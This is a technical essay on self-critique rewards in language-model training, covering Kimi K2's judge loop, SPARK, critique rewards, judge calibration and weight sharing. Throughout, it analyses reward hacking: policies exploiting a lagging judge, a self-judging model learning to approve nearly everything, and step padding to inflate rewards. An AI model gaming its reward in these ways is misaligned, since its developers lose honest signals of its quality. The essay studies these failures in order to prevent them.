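The Kimi Team warns that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident and assertive, even on ambiguous or subjective matters. It attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which prohibit disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong", and to the clarity rubric, which rewards a single, direct answer when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation. The team says K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty, and suggests that later versions of the rubrics could handle uncertainty in a more fine-grained way.

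The rule against hedging isn't in the published list of prescriptive rubrics, which contains only the two rules about praise and justification. Either the list is incomplete or the team applied the justification rule more broadly than its wording suggests. A builder who copies the published rubrics would therefore miss some of what K2's judge enforced.

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. One answer tells them to go. Another also favors going but adds that the decision depends on their savings, which they haven't mentioned. The second is probably better advice, but the first is more definite and has no qualification. If the judge prefers the unqualified answer in most such pairs, the policy will learn to leave qualifications out.

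Checked answers are unlikely to correct this bias. A program that compares a final answer with 400 gives the same result whether or not the solution includes doubts. Maths problems also have one right answer, so training on them might strengthen the judge's preference for definite answers. K2 did well in the Kimi Team's tests of factual questions and faithfulness to source documents, but the team didn't measure whether the model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy.

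### The objective that trains the policy

K2 uses an algorithm that the team developed for K1.5. For each prompt x from the training set D, the previous version of the policy, π_old, writes K answers. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x, y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

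The reward for answer i is r(x, y_i), and r̄(x) is the average reward of the K answers to that prompt. Their difference is positive when the answer scored above that average. The logarithm measures how far training has changed the answer's probability, and is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if less likely. The positive constant τ sets how much change in probability corresponds to a given difference in reward.

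Since the bracket is squared, an answer's loss is smallest when the bracket is zero. That gives each answer a target probability:

$$\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)\; e^{(r(x, y_i) - \bar{r}(x))/\tau}$$

A better-than-average answer should become more likely by a definite factor, and a worse one less likely. A large τ keeps the factors close to 1. For one prompt, the direction in which training moves the weights is

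$$-\nabla_\theta L = \frac{2\tau}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x, y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The bracket replaces the advantage A in the general update. At the start of a round, the policy still equals π_old, so the logarithm is zero and the push on each answer is proportional to its reward minus the group average. This is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The push shrinks as an answer's probability approaches its target and reverses if the probability passes it, whereas GRPO's clipping only removes the incentive for further change.

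The squared form has a rationale in a standard result. Suppose that a developer wants the highest average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from π_old. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^{r/τ} and divides by a constant Z, so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that, for this policy,

$$r(x, y) - \tau \log Z(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} = 0$$

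K2's loss squares the left-hand side after replacing τ log Z, which is hard to compute, with the average reward r̄. This approximation is accurate only when τ is large compared with the spread of rewards.

π_old moves along with the policy, like DeepSeek's regularly replaced reference model, so this restraint doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the starting model overall. If the judge's preferences are slightly wrong in the same direction every round, the policy can move a long way in small permitted steps.

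### From a ranking to four rewards

The objective needs a number for each answer, but the Kimi Team doesn't say how it turns the judge's rankings into numbers. One simple way, assumed here, is to use each answer's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose the policy writes four lighthouse stories and the judge compares all six pairs. Story A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D.

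| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, out of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Win rate, used as the reward | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Reward minus group average (first push) | +1/2 | +1/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| Target change in probability, τ = 1 | × 1.65 | × 1.18 | × 0.85 | × 0.61 |
| Target change in probability, τ = 0.5 | × 2.72 | × 1.40 | × 0.72 | × 0.37 |

The first update pushes A up and D down equally hard, and B and C a third as hard. The values of τ are illustrative, since the team doesn't publish its own. Suppose τ = 1 and A has become 1.35 times as likely after some updates. The logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30, so the push on A has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20. If A had become twice as likely, the logarithm would be 0.69 and the push would be −0.19, which lowers A's probability back towards the target.

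These factors apply to whole stories. If A is 500 tokens long, it becomes 1.65 times as likely when each token becomes only about 0.1% more likely on average. One story changes the model little, but a habit that appears in the winning stories for thousands of prompts is reinforced each time.

Win rates within a group always average 1/2. Each comparison produces one win, so four stories compared in pairs share six wins. Each story is in three comparisons, so its win rate is its wins divided by three. The four win rates add up to 6/3 = 2, which makes the average 2/4 = 1/2. The same holds for groups of any size, and for ties if each story gets half a win. A group of four masterpieces would therefore earn the same set of rewards as a group of four failures, if the judge could rank the stories within each group.

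These rewards rank answers within a group but don't measure the group's overall quality. The average reward would stay at 0.5 throughout the run whether the stories were getting better or worse. To tell which, a developer would have to compare the new stories with something outside the group, such as stories from an earlier version of the policy.

A judge that has to choose a winner can't inflate its scores the way the judge in the meta-rewarding experiment did. It can still be inconsistent, for example by preferring response A to B, B to C and C to A. If all three beat a fourth response, D, each has a win rate of 2/3, and training reinforces them equally.

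Forcing the judge to pick winners is a problem when the stories are equally good. Maths groups stop contributing once every answer is right, but a strict ranking of four stories always produces the rewards in the table, however small the differences between them. The variance of those rewards, which measures how strongly they push the model, is always 5/36, or about 0.14. If the judge can't tell the stories apart and picks winners at random, the variance still averages 1/12, or about 0.08, which is 60% of the variance from a strict ranking.

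As the policy gets better at the maths problems, a growing share of the updates could therefore come from the judge's rankings. GRPO wouldn't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales every strict ranking by the same amount. A developer could count near-equal pairs as ties or drop them, as DeepSeek did when it built preference data. The Kimi Team doesn't say how K2's judge handled ties or whether it compared each pair in both orders.

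### Length, curated examples and variety

The team made three additions to the algorithm that affect open-ended prompts. One is a token budget that depends on the type of task. The training system cuts off and penalizes any answer that exceeds its budget. This limits the growth in length that affected Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model. Within the budget, a judge that prefers longer stories can still push the policy towards them.

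The penalty's effect also depends on how it is combined with the ranking. If story A ran over its budget and the penalty cut its reward from 1 to 0, the average reward would fall to 1/4, and A would be pushed down by 1/4 instead of up by 1/2. C's push would change from −1/6 to +1/12, even though the judge's opinion of C hadn't changed. The Kimi Team doesn't give the size of the penalty or say whether it applies before or after the ranking.

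The team also added a PTX loss, which trains the policy to imitate hand-selected, high-quality examples during reinforcement learning. It is meant to stop the model from forgetting valuable material and from overfitting to the training tasks. The loss doesn't depend on the judge's current verdicts, so if the examples include good stories and advice, it pulls the policy back towards them when the judge favors worse responses. The strength of this effect depends on the weight of the loss and the share of open-ended examples, neither of which the team discloses.

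The team also lowered the sampling temperature during training. Temperature controls how random the policy's word choices are. Early in training, a high temperature makes the stories more varied, so the judge can compare different ideas, not just different wordings of one idea. A lower temperature later makes the answers more reliable. With win rates as rewards, it would also make the four stories more alike without making the updates weaker, so late updates would depend more on fine distinctions or noise.

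### Some of K2's "verifiable" tasks rely on model judges

The loop's ability to correct the judge depends on the quality of its checks. K2's collection of tasks with verifiable rewards, which the team calls a gym, includes maths, science and logic problems with known answers, and programming tasks with tests. For software engineering, the team built environments from GitHub issues and proposed code changes, where a program runs unit tests on the policy's code. These checks don't depend on a language model's opinion, but a test suite can still miss a fault.

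The gym also contains tasks on which a language model gives the verdict:

- For instructions about matters such as length, a program checks the answer. For instructions that need a more nuanced reading, a language model judges compliance. An additional check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions.
- For faithfulness, the team trained a separate judge that looks for sentences making factual claims without support in the context. Its verdicts serve as a reward.
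- For safety, one model writes prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a target model responds, and a judge model uses a task-specific rubric to label the attempt a success or a failure.

The Kimi Team says that the answers used to train the judge come from "verifiable-reward prompts", but doesn't say which parts of the gym it used. Programs corrected the judge if the team used only maths, logic and code, but if it used the whole gym, some of the corrections came from other models, and K2's judge would learn their mistakes as if they were facts. For example, the faithfulness judge might wrongly flag sentences that draw a sound conclusion from several passages.

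The team doesn't identify the language model that judges nuanced instructions, so it could be K2 itself. If so, some of the results used to correct the judge would be its own verdicts, and the loop would be uncorrected to that extent. A builder can avoid this by recording how each reward was produced and updating the judge only on results from programs, at least until people have measured how accurate the model-based checks are.

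The K2 team kept only maths and logic problems of moderate difficulty, measured by how often the fine-tuned model solved them. The policy would then produce both right and wrong answers to the same problem, and a judge can learn from the contrast. But the selection reflects the model's ability before reinforcement learning. As the policy improves, it gives fewer wrong answers to these problems, and the judge may run short of new mistakes to learn from unless the developer adds harder problems.

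### What the Kimi Team doesn't disclose

Four omissions prevent anyone from reproducing the loop from the report alone, or from judging how well it works.

- The loss that updates the judge. The team says that the update distils results from checkable tasks into the judge, which could mean training on pairs, on right-or-wrong verdicts or by reinforcement learning. Each of these could produce a different judge.
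- The frequency of the updates. "Continuously" could mean at every training step or once in several hundred. Between updates, the policy can learn to exploit a judge that isn't being corrected.
- Whether the policy and the judge share one set of weights. The team writes that the model evaluates its own outputs, which suggests that they do. It also writes of a "critic model" that training refines to keep pace with the policy, which would suit a separate copy.
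- An ablation, meaning a comparison with a run that lacks some part of the loop.

The Kimi Team credits the self-critique loop with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding users' intent, but without an ablation, the loop's benefit is unproven. The reported results are for the finished model, which also had new pre-training data, fine-tuning data and verifiable tasks. The team did run controlled comparisons for other parts of K2, including one with two small models that tested a change to the optimiser. A similar test of the loop would need at least three runs on the same prompts: one without the self-critique reward, one with a judge frozen after fine-tuning, and one with a judge that keeps training on checked answers. Comparing the last two would show how much the continued training of the judge adds.

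K2 had the highest win rate of the models compared on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, at 85.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was next at 72.8%, and DeepSeek-V3 had 59.3%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. One would expect K2's lead in creative writing if the self-critique reward worked. However, a language model grades Arena-Hard, and a policy trained to score well with one language model may also score well with another because of qualities that human readers wouldn't value.

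Human votes provide some independent support. On 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where users choose between anonymous answers. The loop therefore probably didn't badly damage K2's answers to ordinary requests, but the ranking doesn't show how much of K2's performance came from the loop rather than the rest of its training.

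### Rewards in Kimi K2.5 and K3

Moonshot AI continued to use a model as a source of rewards after K2. *Kimi K2.5*, published by the Kimi Team in February 2026, describes a successor built on K2 that also handles images and video. The team organised reinforcement learning by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning or coding, and mixed text and image prompts within each. They report that a generative reward model also worked across both kinds of prompt. That term could refer to a judge that shares the policy's weights or to a separate grader, so it doesn't show whether K2.5 still judged its own answers or whether checked answers still corrected the judge.

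K2.5's reward for dividing up work is more explicit. In this part of the training, one model, the orchestrator, can split a task among several subagents that work in parallel. For a task x and solution y, its reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1 r_{\mathrm{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\mathrm{finish}} + r_{\mathrm{perf}}(x, y)$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything alone. But the orchestrator could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards the completion of assigned subtasks. The last term measures the success and quality of the overall solution. The team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the last term counted.

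K2's prescriptive rubrics also patch specific exploits, but the Kimi Team doesn't describe phasing them out. A temporary reward is safer in one respect, because its flaws stop influencing the policy before training ends. Phasing out a reward works only if the remaining reward can be trusted, and for stories that would again mean trusting the judge.

The K2.5 team also froze the subagents' weights and trained only the orchestrator, to avoid instability and the difficulty of working out whether the orchestrator or the subagents were responsible for a result. K2's loop has a similar difficulty because the policy and the judge change together. If the judge starts ranking a different kind of story higher, the stories may have improved or the judge's standards may have changed.

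Moonshot AI restructured post-training for its July 2026 model. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains, at several levels of reasoning effort. According to a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the team trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then distilled them into a single model. During distillation, the final model learns from a capped reward based on the matching teacher's policy, according to a newsletter summary of *Kimi K3*.

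Distillation of this kind needs no judge to rank the final model's stories. If Moonshot AI used a self-critique reward for K3 at all, it probably did so earlier, when training the general-domain teachers. The final model could then pick up any mistaken preferences those teachers had learned, because it would be trained to imitate them without a new judgment of quality. Neither the commentary nor the summary explains how the teachers were rewarded on open-ended prompts, so Moonshot AI may have kept K2's loop, changed it or dropped it.

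## Turning checked answers into training examples for the judge

When a program finds that 399 is the wrong answer to the odd-numbers problem, training updates the policy and then usually discards the answer. A developer can also use that answer to train the judge, because the program's result shows whether the judge's verdict is right. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this in much more detail than the Kimi Team gives for K2.

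### Three lessons from the same answers

SPARK begins with ordinary GRPO on questions with known answers. The training code then turns the checked answers into three kinds of new prompt. Suppose one answer to the odd-numbers problem is 400 and another is 399.

- For a single verdict, the model reads the question and one answer, reasons about it and ends with "Yes" or "No". For 399, the right verdict is "No".
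- For a comparison, the model reads both answers, labelled A and B, and picks the correct one.
- For a repair, the model reads the question and 399, judges the answer and, if it finds it wrong, works out a new one, which the program can compare with 400.

Single verdicts and comparisons teach the model to judge, but a repair mostly teaches it to solve problems, since it can ignore the 399 and start again. The method needs only questions with known answers, not labels from people or a stronger model. Liu and colleagues used between 19,000 and 25,000 such questions for each model.

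A training example can show the judge only the final answer or include the reasoning behind it. If the judge sees only "399", it has to solve the problem itself, so the example is much like extra maths practice. If it also sees the reasoning, it can look for the faulty step. But the label still depends only on the final answer. If a solution reaches the correct answer, 400, through two errors that cancel out, it is labelled "correct" and the judge learns to approve bad reasoning. In one of SPARK's prompts, the judge has to decide whether both the reasoning and the answer are correct, although the program has checked only the answer.

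Liu and colleagues compared training examples that include reasoning with examples that give only final answers, using a model that handles images and text. On tests of judging, the model scored 54.9 with reasoning, 52.7 with final answers only, and 54.1 with both. On maths, it scored 56.9 with either format alone and 58.8 with both. So combining the formats helped the policy, but reasoning alone was at least as good for the judge.

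### How much the lessons added

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, and the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. The judging scores below come from RewardBench 2 and, for the image model, also from VL-RewardBench. The averages count the maths parts of these benchmarks twice.

| Training | Image model: maths | Image model: judging | Text model: maths | Text model: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
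| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO on maths only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| GRPO on judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on both | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

The main gains the paper reports for the image model, 9.7 points in maths and 12.1 in judging, are over the untrained model. Compared with GRPO on maths alone, the gains are 3.6 and 4.1 points. On the maths part of VL-RewardBench, SPARK raised the score from 35.5 to 65.1, but maths training alone raised it to 62.1.

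The text model gives stronger evidence that the judging examples help. Maths training made its judging slightly worse, while SPARK raised its judging score by 12 points. Most of that gain came from the differences between SPARK and GRPO trained on both tasks. Liu and colleagues credit the repair examples and the use of judging data sampled from the current policy, but they didn't test the two separately. A 32-billion-parameter image model's judging score rose less, from 58.0 to 61.0.

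SPARK's maths scores also seem to include an extra step at test time, in which the model judges its own answer and revises it if it finds it wrong. This step lowered the untrained image model's score from 49.1 to 39.9, because the model often misjudged its answers, but raised the score of the model trained on maths alone from 55.2 to 56.6. If SPARK's 58.8 includes this step, its advantage over the maths-only model using the same step is about 2 points.

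Liu and colleagues describe a virtuous circle in which a more accurate judge gives the policy better training signals. But in their experiments, a program sets the policy's reward throughout. Training the model to judge can therefore help the policy only by changing the weights the two roles share, or through revision at test time. SPARK shows how to train a judge during a run, but it doesn't test whether that judge can safely reward the policy.

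### Rewarding critiques that agree with the outcome

*Stepwise Think-Critique* builds the judging into the solution. After each step of reasoning, the model writes a short critique and scores the step 1 or 0. Let z be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s_T be the model's score for the last step, which contains that answer. The critique reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{crit}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_T = z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

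A model that wrongly answers 399 and scores its last step 0 earns nothing for the answer but the full reward for the critique. The critique reward changes only the probabilities of the critique tokens. Otherwise, the model could earn it by writing obviously wrong answers and marking them wrong. The researchers first trained the reasoning alone for about 450 training steps, then switched between rewarding answers and rewarding critiques every 40 steps to reduce conflict between the two objectives.

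The program checks only the final score, but the reward applies to all the critiques. If the model approves an error in its second step, fixes it in the fifth and correctly approves the final answer of 400, training also reinforces the mistaken approval. The researchers expect such errors to average out, because poor critiques should lead to wrong final scores more often than good ones do.

| | After fine-tuning | RL without critique reward | RL with critique reward |
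|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 98.8% | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 11.4% | 21.2% | 42.6% |
| Right steps approved | 94.3% | 93.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong steps rejected | 31.1% | 31.6% | 57.3% |

The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the model caught, although it still missed more than half. The tradeoff was that the model rejected about one right answer in ten. The model also got better at judging intermediate steps, which is encouraging because the program never checked them. However, the step results depend on labels from GPT-5-mini. On one benchmark, GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of steps as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 labeled only 10.1% as wrong, though the critic's overall score was almost the same with either set of labels. All the results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one training seed.

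The researchers then tried using the critiques as a dense reward, which gives feedback on every step. To each step's advantage, they added the normalised scores the model had given to later steps. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. Most of the rise in accuracy came from two small benchmarks, of 30 and 83 problems. On the larger of these, sampling more answers from the original model had raised its measured accuracy by 1.8 points. The researchers concluded that the dense reward gave no robust gain.

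This result matters for self-critique because the model's reasoning was rewarded using its own verdicts, as K2's stories are. The judge had learned from checked outcomes and was still grading maths, yet its verdicts didn't reliably help. One likely reason is that it approved 43% of the wrong steps. The formula also lets the policy raise its reward by adding easy, correct steps. If the model approves 77% of steps, each approved step adds 0.55 to the total and each rejected one subtracts 1.83. The researchers don't report such padding, but anyone who copies the formula should watch for it.

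### How quickly the lessons run out

A comparison training example needs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If c of a question's 8 rollouts are correct, there are c(8 − c) such pairs.

| Correct answers out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wrong pairs | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong answers to learn from | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a judge that always says "correct" | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

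The number of pairs overstates how much useful training data the judge gets. If seven answers are correct and one is wrong, all seven pairs contain the same wrong answer, so the judge trains on a single mistake seven times.

If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a group of eight yields an average of 56p(1 − p) pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. That is 14 pairs at p = 0.5, about 5 at 0.9 and fewer than 1 at 0.99. At p = 0.9, 43% of groups contain no wrong answer, and at 0.99, 92% contain none. So the judge gets hardly any new corrections once the policy answers nearly all its checkable prompts correctly, even though the judge's rankings of stories keep training the policy.

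Besides adding harder problems, a developer can create mistakes for the model to find. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) used a strong language model to rewrite exactly one step of a correct solution, then trained the policy to find the changed step and to pick the original version. Leaving out this training lowered the policy's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 63.0%. This result comes from a single run and measures the policy's answers, not its judging. A program confirmed that only one step had changed, but not that the change was an error, so the label depends on the stronger model having introduced one. Invented mistakes may also differ from those the policy makes.

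### Fresh or stored rollouts

*Trust, But Verify* (2025) turns new solutions into judging prompts within the same iteration, so the judge trains on the policy's current mistakes. This requires no extra solutions, but the supply of mistakes shrinks as the policy improves.

A store of earlier wrong answers can provide training examples the judge would otherwise lack. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model trained without labelled examples checked its own answers against a list of requirements, and its verdicts supplied the reward. It learned to say that almost every requirement was met. By step 400, its accuracy on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while its measured reward rose. To prevent this, the researchers trained the judge on labelled and replayed examples and penalised indiscriminate approval.

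Old mistakes become less useful if the judge learns to recognise them as the work of a weaker model, so it makes sense to use fresh mistakes first and add old ones when there aren't enough. The developer should then measure the judge on fresh answers only, because a high score on old mistakes could hide its failure on fresh ones.

### Measuring the judge when most answers are right

With 7 of 8 answers correct, a judge that approves everything is 87.5% accurate without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the judge's success on right and wrong answers:

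$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of right answers approved} + \text{share of wrong answers rejected}\right)$$

The judge that approves everything scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, whatever the mix of answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing language-model judges because accuracy, precision and F1 all change with the proportion of right answers. Balanced accuracy is a rescaling of Youden's J, which is the sum of the same two shares minus 1.

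On a test set with 29% wrong answers, the fine-tuned judge in *Stepwise Think-Critique* would be 73% accurate and the final judge 76%, compared with 71% for a judge that approved everything. Their balanced accuracies are 55%, 66% and 50% respectively, which makes it much easier to see how poor the fine-tuned judge was and how much the final one improved.

Liu and colleagues used precision, recall and F1 to measure how well the image model judged its own maths answers, and SPARK beat the untrained model on all three. Precision, the share of approved answers that are right, rises when the policy solves more problems, even if the judge hasn't changed. For example, a judge that approved everything would have a precision of about 49% on the untrained model's answers and a higher one on SPARK's. The comparison therefore doesn't separate improvements in judging from improvements in the answers being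 judged.

An unbalanced batch can also teach the judge to give the same verdict every time. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and training led to reward hacking. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also balances every batch, since a policy's answers are often mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. It drops malformed answers and questions the policy never solves, then draws the judge's training examples from many different questions.

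Chen and colleagues rewarded each verdict that matched the check. Over 1,000 steps, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems raised that accuracy only to 46.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training worked almost equally well. Accuracy started at 64.5% and rose to 69.5% with training on judging and 68.8% with training on solving. These are plain accuracies, so part of each change may reflect a change in how often the model says "correct".

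### Single verdicts or pairs

Training examples that pair a right answer with a wrong one suit a judge that will rank stories in pairs, as K2's does. They can also stop the judge from using a question's difficulty to guess whether an answer is right. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. If the judge is trained on single answers, half of them are right overall, but it could be 90% accurate by approving every answer to an easy question and rejecting every answer to a hard one, without learning to recognise wrong answers. When both answers in a pair are to the same question, its difficulty doesn't help the judge choose between them.

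Single verdicts have other advantages. Each needs only one answer, so a developer who has too few wrong answers to one question can use wrong answers to another. The judge can also reject every answer in a bad group, whereas a comparison always produces a winner. A comparison has no right verdict if both answers are correct or both are wrong, so Li and colleagues exclude such pairs.

Balanced single verdicts and comparisons are more alike than they look. Let a₊ be the probability that the judge approves a right answer and a₋ the probability that it approves a wrong one. If a batch contains equal numbers of each, the expected reward for a correct verdict is

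$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_+ + 1 - a_-\right)$$

This is the judge's balanced accuracy, and training can raise it only by widening the gap between a₊ and a₋. *CoVerRL* (2026) similarly argues that balanced verdicts act as implicit preference training. But the judge can still use the difficulty shortcut unless the right and wrong answers come from the same questions.

Experiments haven't settled which kind of training example to use. Liu and colleagues didn't train on either kind alone, and Li and colleagues removed both together, which lowered problem-solving accuracy by 0.9 points. Using both is reasonable, with more weight on the format that the judge will use during the run.

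### Answer order and the reference answer

The correct answer must appear in a random position in each comparison. If it always came first, the judge could get full reward by choosing the first answer without reading either. Li and colleagues randomise the order, but Liu and colleagues don't mention doing so. To check whether the model already has a position bias, a developer can present each test pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

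The judge shouldn't see the reference answer in these training examples. If the prompt contained 400, the judge could reject 399 by comparing the two numbers, and would learn nothing that helps it judge a story, which has no reference answer. SPARK leaves the reference out of its judging prompts, and the program uses it only to check the judge's verdict. Showing the reference makes sense when the task is to decide whether two answers are equivalent, such as "four hundred" and 400, and a simple program can't.

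### Supervised loss or reinforcement learning

After each GRPO update, Li and colleagues use a supervised loss to train the model to produce the right label, which is "Correct" or "Incorrect" for a single answer and "A" or "B" for a pair. This takes little compute because the checking program has already produced the label and the model doesn't have to sample any verdicts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is the right tool when a developer can observe only the outcome of the action taken, but for a judge, the check shows which of the two possible verdicts was right.

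Checking an answer provides a label, but not the written assessment that a generative reward model produces before its verdict. A supervised loss on the label alone trains the model to give a verdict immediately, without looking for errors. With reinforcement learning, the model can write several assessments, and training reinforces those that end in the right verdict. *Trust, But Verify* and Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning for this reason.

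A weak model may need examples before reinforcement learning can work, because it rarely writes a usable assessment by chance. *Stepwise Think-Critique* fine-tuned its model on 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5, and kept only those in which GPT-5's verdict on the final answer matched the program's check.

### Accurate ranking and calibrated confidence

A judge can rank answers correctly without knowing how likely each one is to be right. Confidence is calibrated in the statistical sense if, among all the answers to which the judge gives a 70% chance, about 70% are right. The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the outcomes:

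$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

Here q_i is the stated probability that answer i is right, and c_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three judges assess the same four answers, of which three are right and one is wrong.

| | Each right answer | Wrong answer | Ranks them correctly? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.01 |
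| Judge 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.23 |
| Judge 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No | 0.19 |

Judge 3 is perfectly calibrated on these answers but gives them all the same probability. Judge 2 ranks them correctly, but it is far too confident in the wrong answer and has the worst Brier score of the three. If these probabilities served as rewards in GRPO, Judges 1 and 2 would produce identical advantages, and Judge 3's advantages would all be zero. Calibration therefore isn't necessary for ranking answers within a group, but it matters if the developer wants to drop pairs on which the judge has low confidence or compare its confidence across prompts.

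Rewarding correct verdicts with 1 and wrong ones with 0 doesn't teach the judge calibrated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a judge that always approves it earns 0.6 on average, while one that approves it 60% of the time earns 0.52. Training therefore pushes the judge towards certainty. *SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability", and *Narrow Decision Models* likewise predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

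A developer can use reinforcement learning to train the judge's stated confidence q with a reward of −(q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same penalty to a policy that states confidence in its own answer, but adds c to make the reward c − (q − c)². The added c is essential because, with the penalty alone, a wrong answer given with zero confidence would get the same reward as a right one given with full confidence. A judge that assesses a finished answer can't exploit this, because it can't change whether the answer is right.

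A supervised loss on the labels also encourages calibrated probabilities, but only for the mix of right and wrong answers in the training examples. Suppose a judge trained on equal numbers of each gives an answer a 50% chance of being right. If 7 in 8 of the policy's answers are right, the odds should be seven times as high, which makes the chance 87.5%. A developer who balances the training examples has to make this correction before treating the judge's probabilities as confidence.

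*SanSi* compares supervised training with a Brier-type reward for a model that chooses among fixed options. With each of three seeds, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than a point. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.064 to 0.093 with the Brier-type reward and 0.079 to 0.100 with supervised training. The choice between them therefore matters less for calibration than avoiding a plain 0/1 reward.

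SPARK's comparisons train the model to rank answers, and its verdicts on single answers train the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, as the critique reward in *Stepwise Think-Critique* does. Neither method trains the judge to state calibrated confidence, and neither paper measures calibration.

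## One set of weights or two for the policy and the judge

The Kimi Team doesn't say whether K2's policy and judge share one set of weights, so a builder can't use K2 as a guide in choosing among the three main arrangements. In a shared network, every update changes both the policy and the judge. A separate judge has its own weights, which the developer keeps training during the run. With a refreshed copy, one network trains in both roles, but an older, frozen copy grades the answers until the developer replaces it with a newer one.

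### Memory, computation and delay

The table compares the three arrangements for a policy and a judge of 7 billion parameters each. The figures are based on 2 bytes of memory for each frozen parameter and 16 for each parameter in training. The 16 bytes hold the weight, its gradient and the running averages kept by the Adam optimiser.

| | Shared network | Separate judge | Refreshed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
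| Memory | 112 GB | 224 GB | 126 GB |
| Cost of training the judge | Extra batches for the one network | Extra batches for a second network | Extra batches for the one network |
| Delay before the judge changes with the policy | None | Until the judge's next update | Until the next refresh |
| How a new error in the policy reaches the judge | Through any update | Through the judge's training data | All at once, at a refresh |

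These figures leave out the memory needed to process the text. Sharing weights saves memory but little computation, because a network still has to read every answer and write an assessment. A separate judge can be smaller than the policy, and one with 1.5 billion parameters would add 24 GB instead of 112 GB. For a model of K2's size, even a frozen copy takes about 2 TB.

A shared judge changes at every step, but it doesn't necessarily improve. Let s_θ(y) be the judge's score for an answer y. A small update Δθ that trains the policy also changes this score, by approximately

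$$s_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(y) - s_\theta(y) \approx \nabla_\theta s_\theta(y) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

A policy update doesn't change how a separate judge scores a given story, because it doesn't touch the judge's weights. In a shared network, the update usually does change the score, and nobody has chosen the size or direction of that change. Suppose an update makes solemn closing paragraphs more likely in stories and also raises the judge's score for them. The next round of rewards will then favour them more strongly. Group-relative scoring cancels changes that shift every story's score equally, so only changes that favour some stories over others do harm.

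Dash and colleagues, whose shared judge had learned to approve almost everything, also had it vote three times on each requirement. This and their other remedies prevented that collapse, but accuracy on IFEval was only slightly above the baseline's 73.9%. It reached 74.8%, or 75.6% with a better-tuned penalty for indiscriminate approval.

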